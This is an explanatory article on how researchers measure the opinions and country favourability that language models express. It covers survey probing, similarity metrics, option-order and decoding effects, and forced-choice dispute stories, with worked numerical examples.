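# Measuring the Opinions Language Models Express About Countries and Groups

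## What counts as a language model's opinion

A language model is a computer program that generates text, and every modern chatbot runs on one. Language models tend to treat some countries, religions and ethnic groups more favourably than others, and researchers have borrowed tools from opinion polling, economics and psychology to measure by how much. For example, Ryan, Held and Yang (2024), in *Unintended Impacts of LLM Alignment on Global Representation*, tested Starling 7B, a reward model, which is a program that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a number for how good the answer is. They gave it the question "Where are you from?" with the reply "I am from {country}", and filled in one country after another. Replies that named English-speaking Western countries got higher scores than replies that named countries in the Middle East and Africa.

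A chatbot isn't from anywhere, so all of those replies are equally false, and an unbiased scorer should give them similar scores. Yet the scores differ by region. Whether this means Starling has a low opinion of Africa depends on what counts as a language model's opinion.

Here, a model's "opinion" means a regularity in its outputs under a stated procedure, with no claim that the model believes anything. Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues (2023) put American poll questions to nine models in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* They use "LM opinions" for brevity and say in a footnote that they do not view models as having opinions of their own, only as reflecting those of the people involved in their design. The definition used here makes no assumption about the source of a regularity, since one can measure it before knowing where it came from. Researchers still disagree about whether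 "belief" is a useful word for anything in a model. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, found that one inferred number, which they interpret as a degree of belief, predicts the answers of highly capable models across 16 different prompts. Their tasks included kidney-disease screening but not judgements of countries.

The stated procedure matters because the same model can yield an opinion under one procedure and none under another. In *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?*, Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues (2024) gave ten models the 62 propositions of the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire with four options from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree" and no neutral one. Two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 produced only one usable answer in total when they were not instructed to pick an option. When they were, at least 80% of their answers were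 usable. A researcher can therefore report GPT-3.5's answer on whether the rich are too highly taxed, as long as the report also says that the model was instructed to choose. Röttger and colleagues recommend local claims, about a model in a given setting, over global ones. Requiring a choice can also hide how often a model would otherwise give a neutral reply. In *Mind the Gap* (2026), a test of 24 models that allowed replies such as "Depends", neutral replies made up between 48.2% and 100% of the answers to direct questions about preferences.

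Many of the opinions in this literature are implicit, meaning that they show in a model's choices, wording or scores, whether or not the model states them. OpenAI's GPT-4o may answer no if asked whether it prefers one country's population to another's. Yet *Utility Engineering* (2025) found that its answers to a long series of pairwise choices fitted a scale that valued one life in Japan about as much as ten in the United States. *Poli-Bias* (Abboud, Djuhera and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that describes one country's military action as a "security operation" and the same action by another country as an "invasion". Such a model "favours" the first country only in the sense that it treats that country more gently, not that it endorses it.

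Direct questions can also reveal less than indirect ones. In *LLMs Mirror Country-Specific Gender Patterns If Asked, but Skew Male* (2026), models that matched a country's gender patterns when asked directly shifted towards men when they generated media content in Hindi, Yoruba or Swahili. In the GPT-4o case, "implicit" refers to an unstated judgement, but in *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) it refers to a person's group, which the prompt hints at through cues and never names. Models that avoided stereotypes when the group was named showed more of them when it was only hinted at, although this effect nearly disappeared when the text itself made the answer clear.

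### Resembling a people and favouring a country

A language model's "opinion" can mean either of two quantities that are easy to confuse. Population resemblance is how closely the model's survey answers match those of a country's people, such as Nigerians. Favourability is how well the model treats or rates the country itself, in this case Nigeria.

Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, measured population resemblance. They collected 2,556 questions from two cross-national surveys, recorded the probability that a model from Anthropic gave to each option, and compared it with the share of people in each country who had chosen that option. The model's answers were closest to those of people in the USA, Canada, Australia and some European and South American countries. Ryan and colleagues, who used the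 same dataset, point out that it measures agreement with the opinions of certain countries, not opinions about them. A question about alcohol or marriage need not mention any country, so the resemblance is not yet evidence that the model is biased in favour of those countries.

The difference is clear in one question from the dataset, in which pollsters asked people whether drinking alcohol is morally acceptable. The example below uses real American and Nigerian figures and a hypothetical model.

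| Answer | Americans | Nigerians | Invented model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Morally acceptable | 33% | 6% | 10% |
| Morally unacceptable | 16% | 69% | 65% |
| Not a moral issue | 47% | 17% | 18% |
| Depends on the situation | 4% | 7% | 7% |

The overlap between two columns is the sum of the smaller figure in each row. By this measure, the model overlaps with Nigerians by 95% and with Americans by 48%. Suppose the same model is also given a series of stories about disputes between Nigeria and a neighbour, with each country playing each part equally often, and it blames Nigeria in 80% of them. Its population resemblance to Nigerians is then high, but its favourability towards Nigeria is low. These results are compatible, because a person can share most of the values of Nigerians and still think badly of Nigeria's foreign policy.

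The opposite combination turns up in real models. Haslett, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Made-in China, Thinking in America*, gave two surveys of moral values to ten Chinese-made and ten American-made models, including Qwen2.5-72B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Both groups of models answered both surveys more like Americans than like Chinese people. Bladon and Bent (2026), in *It's the Humans, Not the Data*, gave a smaller Qwen 2.5 model stories of disputes between two countries and asked it which country had acted more justifiably. In disputes involving China, the odds were about 18 to 1 in China's favour. Qwen 2.5 therefore seems to answer moral questions more like Americans do while favouring China in disputes. The two studies used different sizes of the model (72 billion and 7 billion parameters), so this is a pattern across the Qwen 2.5 family and has not been shown in a single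 model.

"Low" resemblance is also relative. Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2025), in *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion*, scored resemblance from 0 to 1 over 144 questions and 66 countries and regions. DeepSeek-R1, another Chinese model, scored 0.897 for the United States and 0.786 for Egypt. Egypt's score was near the bottom, even though 0.786 sounds like agreement, so such scores are better for ranking countries than for judging how closely a model matches any one of them.

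### Tokens, training stages and reward models

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text, it computes the probability that each token in its vocabulary comes next. After "The capital of Nigeria is", most of the probability should go to "Abuja" or the first piece of it, a little to "Lagos", and almost none to "banana". To generate text, software picks a token, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. A researcher with access to the probabilities can see how likely the other tokens were, which the text alone doesn't show.

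Developers first train a chatbot's model to predict the next token in a huge body of text. This produces a base model, which continues a text but does not reliably answer questions. All later training is called post-training, and it turns the base model into a chat model. Post-training often consists of fine-tuning on example answers, followed by preference tuning, which uses judgements of which answer is better. For example, Starling LM began as the base model Mistral 7B, which became OpenChat 3.5 through fine-tuning. Preference tuning with judgements from OpenAI's GPT-4 then turned OpenChat 3.5 into Starling LM.

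Many developers release both base and chat versions of a model, so researchers can investigate at which stage an opinion appeared. Before post-training, all the models in Ryan and colleagues' main survey comparison agreed more with Nigerians than with Americans. Afterwards, they agreed more with Americans. This is a change in population resemblance, and it leaves open how the models treat Nigeria. The chat version of Qwen 2.5 made pro-China choices, while the matching base model showed no clear preference. Bladon and Bent caution that a base model may have a leaning that their questions failed to bring out. One of their seven base models, GLM 4 from the Chinese company Zhipu, behaved quite unlike the rest, and they suspect that Zhipu had already trained it on instruction-style data before releasing it as a base model.

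Preference tuning often relies on a reward model, though some methods skip it and train the chat model on the judgements directly. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) describes the usual construction. Developers take an existing language model, remove the part that produces next-token probabilities, and put in its place a layer that produces one number. They then train it on pairs of answers until the preferred answer in each pair tends to get the higher number. The link between scores and preferences is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952:

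P(y1 preferred to y2) = exp(r1) / (exp(r1) + exp(r2))

Here y1 and y2 are two answers to the same prompt, r1 and r2 are their scores, and exp is the exponential function. If two replies to "Where are you from?" score −1.0 and −2.5, then exp(−1.0) is 0.368 and exp(−2.5) is 0.082, so the predicted chance that a judge prefers the higher-scoring reply is 0.368 / (0.368 + 0.082), or 82%. Adding 10 to both scores leaves the result at 82%, because only the gap between them matters. A negative reward therefore doesn't indicate dislike, and a score for Nigeria is meaningful only in comparison with another country's score. The scores also depend on the judge, which for Starling was again GPT-4 rather than a panel of people.

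### Log-odds and perplexity

The odds between two answers are the ratio of their probabilities, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. In the example, the odds are 82 to 18, or about 4.5 to 1, and the logarithm of 4.5 is 1.5, which equals the difference between the two scores. They are equal because dividing one answer's Bradley-Terry probability by the other's cancels the shared denominator and leaves exp(r1 − r2). The difference between two answers' rewards is therefore the log-odds of the judge choosing the first over the second.

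When a language model has to choose between options A and B, the log-odds are log P(A) − log P(B). Zero means no preference, +1 means odds of about 2.7 to 1 for A, and +3 means about 20 to 1. Negative values favor B. In Bladon and Bent's test, the Qwen 2.5 base model scored −0.15 on China, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and the chat model scored +2.91. Log-odds are useful because equally strong preferences for and against China are the same distance from zero, which isn't true of raw odds (18 and 0.056).

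Log-odds compare two answers. For a whole sentence, researchers often use perplexity, a measure of how unlikely a model finds a text. To compute it, take the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to each token in turn, average these, flip the sign and apply the exponential function:

perplexity = exp(−(log p1 + log p2 + … + log pN) / N)

A sentence of four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25 has a perplexity of about 2.8. This means the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step. A lower perplexity means the sentence was more expected. Ryan and colleagues used perplexity to rank countries, with sentences such as "{country} has the best flag, in my opinion". However, an expected sentence is not necessarily one the model would endorse. A sentence about France may get a lower perplexity than the same sentence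 about Kyrgyzstan simply because "France" is a more common word.

### Where researchers read an opinion

There are five places to look for a language model's opinion, and the most familiar is the option it chooses in a multiple-choice question. Santurkar and colleagues take the next-token probabilities of the option letters, ignore all other tokens, and rescale the letters' probabilities to add up to 1. They can then compare this spread of answers with a poll. Recording only the most probable letter would lose a lot of information. On whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more, the model in Durmus and colleagues' study gave "A strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it. The model would look like a typical American if only its most probable answer were recorded, but its probabilities are far more one-sided than the American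 public's answers.

Free text is closer to what users see but harder to score, because a person or a program has to decide which side an answer takes. The same model answered a question about sex between unmarried adults with "Depends on the situation", followed by a statement that as an AI system it has no personal beliefs on such issues. A scorer who counts only the letter of the chosen option will record an opinion, but one who also reads the statement may well record none.

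A researcher can write a sentence that expresses an opinion and measure the probability the model assigns to it, usually as perplexity. This is useful for base models because it doesn't require an answer from the model.

Another kind of evidence is a difference between responses to swapped prompts, which can't be seen in any single output. Abboud and colleagues wrote 61 templates for conflicts between two countries, made each country the aggressor in turn, and compared the two responses. The rest of the prompt stays the same, so a consistent difference suggests that the countries' names caused it. But two long responses always differ a little, so they ran the same test on invented countries, such as Estrygon and Barataria, which a model can't have learned about in training. Only a difference larger than the one found for invented countries counts as treatment of a country.

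The reward score, where Starling's leaning showed, can be used to measure either quantity. Elle (2025), in *Reward Model Perspectives*, scored every option of a survey question and extended the Bradley-Terry formula from two answers to all of them, which turns the scores into a distribution of answers and so measures population resemblance. Comparing the scores for one sentence with different country names in it measures favourability. Either way, the scores partly reflect the language model that the reward model was built on. Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, discuss two reward models that the same developer trained on the same preference data, one built on Google's Gemma and the other on Meta's Llama. When the prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, the Gemma-based model gave its top scores to variants of "Love"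 and the Llama-based model to variants of "Freedom". The next-token probabilities of Gemma and Llama themselves lean the same way, so some of the difference was there before the reward models were trained on preference data.

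## Multiple-choice surveys and how to read the answers

The most common way to measure a language model's opinions is to give it questions from an opinion poll. Pollsters have already put these questions to thousands of people, so a researcher can compare the model's answers with human ones. Santurkar and colleagues built a dataset called OpinionQA from 1,498 questions in 15 American polls by the Pew Research Center. They used it to compare models with 60 groups of Americans, such as Democrats and people over 65. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA to compare models with people in different countries. Of its 2,556 questions, 2,203 come from Pew's international surveys and 353 from the World Values Survey, a research project that has polled people around the world since 1981.

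### From a question to a distribution of answers

One question in GlobalOpinionQA asks whether employers should favour a country's own people over immigrants when jobs are scarce. The options run from "Agree strongly" to "Disagree strongly", with "Don't know" at the end. Durmus and colleagues give the model the question and its options, labelled A, B, C and so on. They also begin the model's reply with something like "my answer would be" and an opening bracket. The next token should then be a letter, and they record the probability of each one.

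Suppose a question has three options, and the model gives A a probability of 0.42, B 0.12 and C 0.06. These add up to 0.60, which is the option coverage. The other 0.40 belongs to tokens that aren't options, such as the first word of "As an AI, I have no opinion". Dividing each letter's probability by 0.60 gives 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the researcher compares these three numbers with human answers.

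The division hides the coverage. A model with probabilities of 0.0042, 0.0012 and 0.0006 would end up with the same three numbers, although it would almost never reply with a letter. A study should therefore report coverage alongside the answers. Researchers can also easily look up the wrong token, because a model can have one token for "A" and another for "A" with a space before it. *Revisiting LLM Value Probing Strategies* (Shen, Singh and colleagues, 2025) found that some models, such as Bloomz, gave a higher probability to the version with the space. Switching between versions could change the top answer on more than half of the questions.

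Many polls let people decline to answer. A refusal has no place on a scale from "A great deal" to "Not at all", so it needs separate treatment. Santurkar and colleagues leave the refusal option out when they rescale the probabilities of the answer letters, and report its share of the probability separately.

### Measuring similarity

Suppose that 60%, 30% and 10% of people in country A chose the three options, and 20%, 30% and 50% of people in country B. To compare the model with each country, Durmus and colleagues use the Jensen-Shannon distance. It builds on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another:

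KL(P, M) = p1 × log2(p1/m1) + p2 × log2(p2/m2) + p3 × log2(p3/m3)

Jensen-Shannon divergence = ½ KL(P, M) + ½ KL(Q, M)

Here P is the model's distribution, Q is the country's, and M is the average of the two. With logarithms to base 2, the result runs from 0 for identical answers to 1 for answers with no option in common.

For country A, M is (0.65, 0.25, 0.10). The model's divergence from M is 0.7 × log2(0.7/0.65) + 0.2 × log2(0.2/0.25) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.1). The three terms are 0.0748, −0.0644 and 0, which add up to about 0.010. Country A's divergence from M is also about 0.010, so the average is 0.010. For country B, M is (0.45, 0.25, 0.30), the two divergences are 0.223 and 0.213, and the average is 0.218.

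The Jensen-Shannon distance is the square root of the divergence. Subtracting either one from 1 gives a similarity score, but the two scores look very different:

| | Country A | Country B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Jensen-Shannon divergence | 0.010 | 0.218 |
| Similarity (1 − divergence) | 0.99 | 0.78 |
| Jensen-Shannon distance | 0.100 | 0.467 |
| Similarity (1 − distance) | 0.90 | 0.53 |

Durmus and colleagues use one minus the distance, so their scores are the same kind as 0.90 and 0.53. Other papers are less clear about whether they use the distance or the divergence. Shen and colleagues title their explanation "Jensen-Shannon Divergence" but label their results "JS distance". *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions* (Libovický, 2026) calls the measure in GlobalOpinionQA a distance in one place and a divergence in another.

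Using the distance, which is the square root of the divergence, can change which country comes out closer to a model when results are averaged over several questions. It can't change the order on a single question, because taking square roots keeps numbers in the same order. Suppose a model's divergence from country C is 0.04 on each of two questions, and its divergence from country D is 0 on the first and 0.09 on the second. The average divergence is lower for C (0.04 against 0.045), but the average distance is lower for D (0.15 against 0.20).

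Neither version takes the order of the options into account. If everyone in a country answers "A great deal", a model that always picks "A fair amount" and a model that always picks "Not at all" both get a similarity of 0. Santurkar and colleagues use a case like this to argue for the Wasserstein distance, which numbers the options 1, 2, 3, 4 and measures how far answers would have to move along that scale to turn one distribution into the other. They divide this distance by the largest possible one and subtract the result from 1. On a four-option scale, the first model then scores 0.67 and the second 0. But this measure needs options with a natural order. "Not a moral issue", an option in the question about sex between unmarried adults, has no obvious place between "Morally acceptable" and "Morally unacceptable".

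### Three ways to ask about a country

In 2023, Durmus and colleagues put their questions to one of Anthropic's models in three ways. When they asked in plain English, the model's answers were closest to those of Americans and other, mostly Western, populations, as described in the previous section. Most of the model's training text was in English, and most of the people who gave feedback on its answers were North Americans.

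The second prompt asked how someone from a particular country would answer. When it named China or Russia, the model's answers became most similar to those of Chinese or Russian people, but some shifted too far. On sex between unmarried adults, naming Russia raised the model's probability for "Morally unacceptable" from 0.8% to 73.9%, while only about 31% of Russians chose that answer. "Morally acceptable" got 0.5%, compared with 42.1% of Russians. The model seems to have reproduced a stereotype of Russian opinion, yet its average similarity to Russians' answers still went up.

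For the third prompt, the researchers had the model translate the questions into Russian, Chinese and Turkish, and native speakers checked the translations. The model's answers still did not match those of people who speak these languages. When asked in Russian, it gave answers closer to those of Americans, Canadians and some Europeans than to those of Russians. Another question asked whether people should be free to call for violent protests or the government should be able to stop them. When asked in Turkish, the model chose free speech, although 57% of Turkish respondents said the government should be able to stop such calls. When the researchers asked in English how someone from Turkey would answer, the model picked the majority view.

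### Newer models

Liu and colleagues tested eight models in a 2025 study that appeared at the AI conference AAAI in 2026. The newest model, OpenAI's GPT-5 from August 2025, had the highest average similarity across countries, at 0.862. GPT-4, Llama 3, Qwen 2.5 and the two DeepSeek models were close behind, while GPT-3.5 and Aya 23 scored lower.

These scores are not comparable with those from 2023, because Liu and colleagues took all their questions from the World Values Survey, used the Wasserstein measure, and did not read token probabilities. They showed each model five examples and asked it to write a percentage for every option. This method works even when a developer keeps the token probabilities private, and *Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) provides some support for it. That study used eight methods to produce 32 million simulated answers to American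 and German political surveys, and written percentages came closest to the real distributions of opinion. But a model that writes "31%" may be estimating how people would answer rather than how often it would pick that option itself.

Liu and colleagues also got a better result from translation. Across the eight models, average similarity to Chinese people's answers rose from 0.812 to 0.837 when the questions were in Chinese. Using a country's own language raised similarity in more than 82% of 240 comparisons. This conflicts less with the 2023 result than it seems to, because answers can move towards those of a language's speakers and still be closer to Americans' answers. With questions in English, DeepSeek-R1's score was 0.080 higher for the United States than for China, and switching to Chinese raised its score for China by only 0.032. Liu and colleagues used the survey's own translations,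 so a model's translation errors can't have affected the questions.

### Preferences for a letter or a position

A similarity score assumes that the model responds to the content of the options. In *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023) tested this assumption with 43 models and 25 questions from the US Census Bureau's annual American Community Survey. They presented the options of each question in every possible order, with a cap of 5,000 orders for the longest questions and 50 for OpenAI's models. A model that responds only to content should choose each letter equally often across these orders. All the models showed a substantial preference for A, and the smaller ones often chose it almost every time.

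If a model gives the letter A a probability of 60% on any yes-or-no question, it will seem to favour whichever answer comes first. Its average probability for "yes" over both orders is 50%, which correctly shows that it has no leaning on the question. Another model might give "yes" 80% in one order and 50% in the other. Its average is 65%, which still shows a leaning towards "yes".

A preference for a letter is different from a preference for a position in the list. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues still found a preference for A when they moved that letter to other positions. Not every model prefers A. *GYROval* (Didenko, Shabanova et al., 2026) cites earlier results from 1,000 questions with an equal number of correct answers under each letter. LLaMA-30B picked A most often (34.6%) and D least often (15.8%), while GPT-3.5 picked C most often (32.3%). Averaging over different orders deals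 with both kinds of preference. Rotating the options so that each appears once in each position is enough, and takes 4 prompts for a question with four options, compared with 24 for every possible order. Repeating the same prompt doesn't help, because the preference is the same each time.

People are also sensitive to the form of a question. They tend to agree with statements, and in written surveys they favour options near the top of the list. In *Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?*, Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested whether models have the same habits. They made 2,578 pairs of questions and collected 50 answers to each question from each of nine models. In some pairs, the second question had a change known to sway people, such as a reversed list of options or a missing middle option. In others, it had typos or scrambled letters, which don't change how people answer.

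None of the nine models followed the human pattern for all five biases tested, and misspellings significantly changed the answers of every model. Even Llama 2 70B, the most human-like model, reacted to misspellings in the tests for three of the five biases. Models that better matched the distribution of human opinions did not react to wording more like humans. A good match with a country's answers is therefore weak evidence that a model can stand in for the country's people in a new survey.

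### Comparing with random answers

Once Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues had averaged over the different orders, the base models' answers were almost random. They measured randomness with normalised entropy, which is 0 when one option has all the probability and 1 when every option has the same share. In the census, entropy is high for the question about sex, because men and women are about equally common, and low for the question about having given birth in the past year, because most people answer "no". The base models' entropy was close to 1 on every question. The chat models' entropy varied more, but their answers were still closer to random ones than to the census. Even GPT-4, which resembled the census most, gave answers closer to the census than to random ones on only 6 of the 25 questions.

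A chatbot has no sex, income or health insurance, so random answers to a census are reasonable. A related pattern in the opinion surveys behind OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA is more worrying. Almost every model the researchers tested seemed most similar to the groups whose answers were spread most evenly over the options.

A program that picks one of the three options at random has a similarity of 0.72 to country A and 0.84 to country B, measured as one minus the Jensen-Shannon distance. The program has no opinions, and it scores higher for country B only because people's answers there are more evenly divided among the options.

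This could explain some of the results from OpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues found that base models' answers were closest to those of moderates, people with low incomes, Protestants and Catholics, and suggested that this came from the internet text the models were trained on. All the models matched widowed people and people over 65 poorly. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues show that, in these polls, the well-matched groups' answers are the closest to random within their categories, while those of widowed people and people over 65 are the furthest from random.

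The same could be true of countries. When Durmus and colleagues shuffled the options, their main conclusions stayed largely the same. Liu and colleagues also shuffled them, and the countries' scores before and after had a correlation of at least 0.966 for every model. So a preference for certain letters probably doesn't explain the ranking of countries. These results don't rule out an effect of how divided each country is, because shuffling the options doesn't change that.

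A researcher can check for this effect by scoring random answers against every country and reporting how much better or worse the model scores. In the example, the model scores higher than random answers for country A (0.90 against 0.72) and far lower for country B (0.53 against 0.84). How divided people are therefore does not fully explain the model's resemblance to A. GPT-5's average of 0.862 is hard to interpret without the same comparison.

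Liu and colleagues offer a different baseline, the average of human answers across all countries. DeepSeek-R1 had surprisingly high scores for Slovakia and Mongolia, but the average human answers were even closer to those two countries' answers, so the model's high scores are not evidence of a special resemblance.

### The first token and the written answer

The letter with the highest probability may not be the answer the model writes. If a reply is about to begin with "Sure" or "I can't", the probabilities of A, B and C at that point describe replies the model is unlikely to give. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024), in *My Answer is C*, compared the most probable letter with the written answer for six chat models on 414 questions from OpinionQA. They trained a classifier on hand-labelled replies to sort the written answers into options, and it was right 99% of the time.

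The most probable letter differed from the written answer in 66.2% of cases for Llama 2 7B and 13.3% for Llama 2 70B. Refusals explained part of this, as Llama 2 7B refused to answer up to 51.4% of the questions, but many mismatches did not involve refusal. Santurkar and colleagues had found refusal rates as low as 1–2% in the models they tested by reading the probability of the "Refused" option. That method misses refusals that a model would write in its own words.

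Stricter instructions usually reduced the mismatch, but giving an example could increase it. C was the most probable letter for Llama 2 70B about 85% of the time when the prompt included a sample question with the answer "C", compared with 32.1% when the prompt only told the model to start with a letter.

Users see the written answer, which is a good reason to prefer it to the first token. The written answer was also more consistent when Wang and colleagues shuffled the options, for every model except Mixtral. *Look at the Text* (2024) likewise found that written answers are more robust to changes in the prompt, except with Mistral. Its first token matched its written answer, so both methods were about equally robust.

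Shen and colleagues reached a different conclusion after giving ten chat models 206 questions from the World Values Survey. They compared three methods: reading the probability of the letter, collecting written answers, and computing the perplexity of a complete option such as "A. Strongly agree". To convert perplexities into percentages, they divided 1 by each option's perplexity and rescaled the results to add up to 1. Perplexities of 2 and 4 become 0.5 and 0.25, and then 67% and 33%. The perplexity method was the most stable when they changed the wording of the prompt, the order of the options or the labels. Written answers were more stable than letter probabilities in the Llama and Qwen models when the options changed, but neither of these two methods was consistently better when the prompt changed.

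Perplexity may be stable partly because it is an average over tokens. The words after the letter are easy to predict, since they are already in the prompt, and including them in the average shrinks the difference between options. Suppose the letters A and B have probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and four equally predictable tokens follow each. The ratio between the two options then falls from 9 to the fifth root of 9, about 1.55, and a 90% to 10% split becomes 61% to 39%. Flatter distributions tend to change less when the prompt changes. They also look more like the answers of a divided country, so a score based on perplexity is not comparable with one based on letter probabilities.

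Shen and colleagues point out that stability is not enough, since a method that gave every option the same probability would be perfectly stable but meaningless. They also had the models rate actions in everyday situations, such as taking in elderly parents or finding them a care home. In most cases, the correlation between these ratings and the survey answers was only 0.1 to 0.3, so a model's answer about the importance of family poorly predicts the advice it would give a family.

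Ahnert and colleagues tested a compromise in which the software lets the model write only valid options. They varied the order of the options and whether they were labeled with letters, and measured agreement on a scale where 0 is chance level and 1 is perfect. For models with 32 to 70 billion parameters, agreement was 0.27 with first-token probabilities and 0.74 with restricted answers. However, the models were answering as individual voters, so this gap may not appear when a model answers as itself.

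### One answer or many

A researcher who collects written answers must also choose how the software picks each token. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, while sampling draws one at random according to the probabilities. If a model's probabilities for three options are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, greedy decoding produces the first option every time. The recorded answers are then 100%, 0% and 0%, and the model's similarity to country A falls from 0.90 to 0.51 only because of the decoding method.

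Libovický measured this effect with 143 questions from the World Values Survey and four models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. One measure, the mean squared difference, rescales answers to run from 0 to 1, squares the gap between the model's average answer and the human average on each question, and averages the results over all questions. When the models gave only a number, Mistral 7B's difference from Americans was 0.094 with greedy decoding and 0.041 with sampling. By the same measure, Americans and Britons differ by 0.009, and Germans and Iranians by 0.069. The decoding setting, which many readers would overlook, therefore determined whether Mistral was further from Americans than Germans are from Iranians. The other three models also looked closer to Americans with sampling. Of the 25 earlier studies that Libovický lists, three used greedy decoding and seven took a single sample for each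 question.

A handful of samples isn't enough either. Researchers often sample at a temperature of 0.7, which makes likely tokens more likely. Shen and colleagues calculate that at this setting, an option that starts with a 10% probability has an 81% chance of never appearing in five samples. Libovický recommends dozens of samples.

Whether sampling brings a model's answers closer to Americans' can depend on the measure. For LLaMA 3, sampling reduced the mean squared difference from 0.098 to 0.073 but increased the KL divergence from 1.71 to 2.99. This can happen because the first measure compares average answers and the second compares whole distributions.

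Both measures also treat each question separately, whereas people's opinions on different questions are often correlated. For instance, people who want religion to play a larger role in society may be more likely to think that mothers of young children should stay at home. Libovický calculated the correlations between the answers to every pair of questions, and then how much these correlations differed between populations. The differences between countries ranged from 0.64 to 0.95, while those between the models and Americans ranged from 1.17 to 2.13. A model can thus come close to the American average on many questions without combining opinions the way Americans do.

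### When to use a survey

Surveys remain useful because every model gets the same questions, there are human answers from dozens of countries, and repeating the questions takes little compute. Running all of GlobalOpinionQA with the options in four different orders takes about 10,000 prompts, each needing only a one-token reply. Surveys therefore work well for comparing models, or two versions of one model, under a fixed procedure. Didenko and colleagues gave 20 models scenarios with two legitimate choices and varied the role, topic, language and temperature. The models' ranking stayed stable even when their scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, so a ranking is safer to report than a score.

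Discarding questions on which a model has no stable answer also helps. Ceron, Falk and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Prompt Brittleness*, used 239 statements from questionnaires that help voters in seven European countries choose a party. They paraphrased and negated each statement, swapped the order of the options and collected 30 answers to every prompt. They counted a statement only if the model took the same position throughout. Larger models passed this test more often, and base models never did. On the remaining statements, the models tended to support environmental protection and the welfare state but had no consistent preferences on foreign policy or migration.

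Surveys are less suited to measuring favourability, which a similarity score doesn't capture. But many GlobalOpinionQA questions are about particular countries, and a researcher can see directly from the model's answers to those questions how it rates each country.

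## Forced choices between two countries

Another way to measure favourability is to put two countries into one story and make the model choose which behaved better. Bladon and Bent did this with 79 short stories about international disputes. In one, a military aircraft from country A enters country B's airspace, and country B shoots it down, killing the crew. Country A blames a navigation error for the incursion, while country B says it was deliberate.

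The stories cover 13 kinds of dispute, such as border skirmishes, espionage, cyberattacks and trade coercion. Eight countries (China, the United States, France, Japan, Australia, Canada, Indonesia and Venezuela) take turns in the two roles, which makes 28 pairs. Bladon and Bent gave the stories in English, French and Chinese to seven base models and their chat versions, from Western developers (Mistral, Meta and Google) and Chinese ones (Alibaba, Baichuan, 01.AI and Zhipu). The model has to answer A or B, and the result is the log-odds between the two letters, signed so that positive numbers favour China.

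### What the raw log-odds mix together

Part of any single result comes from the model's preference for a letter or position, which also affects surveys. Suppose China is option A, and the model gives A a probability of 0.70 and B 0.20. The log-odds for China are log(0.70/0.20) = 1.25, or odds of 3.5 to 1. When the countries swap places, China gets 0.45 as option B and the other country gets 0.50, so the log-odds for China are log(0.45/0.50) = −0.11. The mean of the two log-odds is 0.57, or odds of about 1.8 to 1.

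Half the gap between the two results is 0.68, which is the advantage of being option A, whichever country that is. It raises China's score in the first prompt (0.57 + 0.68 = 1.25) and lowers it in the second (0.57 − 0.68 = −0.11), so it cancels in the mean. A researcher who used only the first prompt would have reported almost twice the true odds.

A model may also side with whichever country was attacked. If China were the aggressor in most of the stories, China would score badly for that reason alone. Each type of story therefore has two versions, one in which the country named first is the aggressor and one in which it is the defender. Every country appears in both roles, and being named first isn't correlated with being the aggressor.

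The last safeguard is for models that pick a country's name whatever the question is. Bladon and Bent ask about every story twice, once which country acted "more justifiably" and once which acted "less justifiably". A model that favours China should choose China the first time and its opponent the second time. A model that chooses China both times has some bias towards the name but hasn't judged the country favourably.

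They kept a story only if the answers to the two questions pointed in opposite directions in at least 70% of the 42 combinations of model and language. Of the 79 stories, 31 passed. The filter doesn't seem to have selected stories that exaggerate the effect, although it relied on answers from the same models they were testing. With a threshold of 50%, 75 stories pass and the effects keep their direction. With 90%, 18 pass and the Qwen chat model's score for China only rises from +2.91 to +3.05.

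All versions of DeepSeek's 7-billion-parameter model were also dropped because of their results on the paired questions. Real preferences should produce a negative correlation between a model's scores on the two questions, but the correlation for the DeepSeek base version was +0.91. For the Qwen chat model, it was −0.62.

### Option coverage

Like rescaled survey answers, log-odds don't show option coverage. In the example above, coverage is 0.90 in one order and 0.95 in the other, so the model would nearly always choose one of the two countries. For the chat version of GLM 4, coverage was about 0.00000003. Almost all the probability was on a newline, so the model appeared to refuse to answer.

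Bladon and Bent checked this by letting GLM write freely. All 15 replies began with a newline followed immediately by a letter in brackets, and none contained a refusal, so the newline was a formatting habit. They then added the newline to the end of the prompt and read the probabilities at the next position, where coverage was between 0.91 and 0.99.

Yi 1.5, from 01.AI, needed a similar correction, and its results show that low coverage can reverse a finding as well as make it noisy. The chat model gave an opening bracket a probability of 40% and gave most of the rest to the beginnings of longer replies, such as "Given" and "I". Yi's base model scored −0.47 on China. Without a correction, the chat model scored −0.22, which suggested that post-training had moved Yi 0.25 towards China. When the prompt supplied the bracket, coverage rose to 1.00 and the chat model scored −0.72, which is 0.25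 further from China than the base model.

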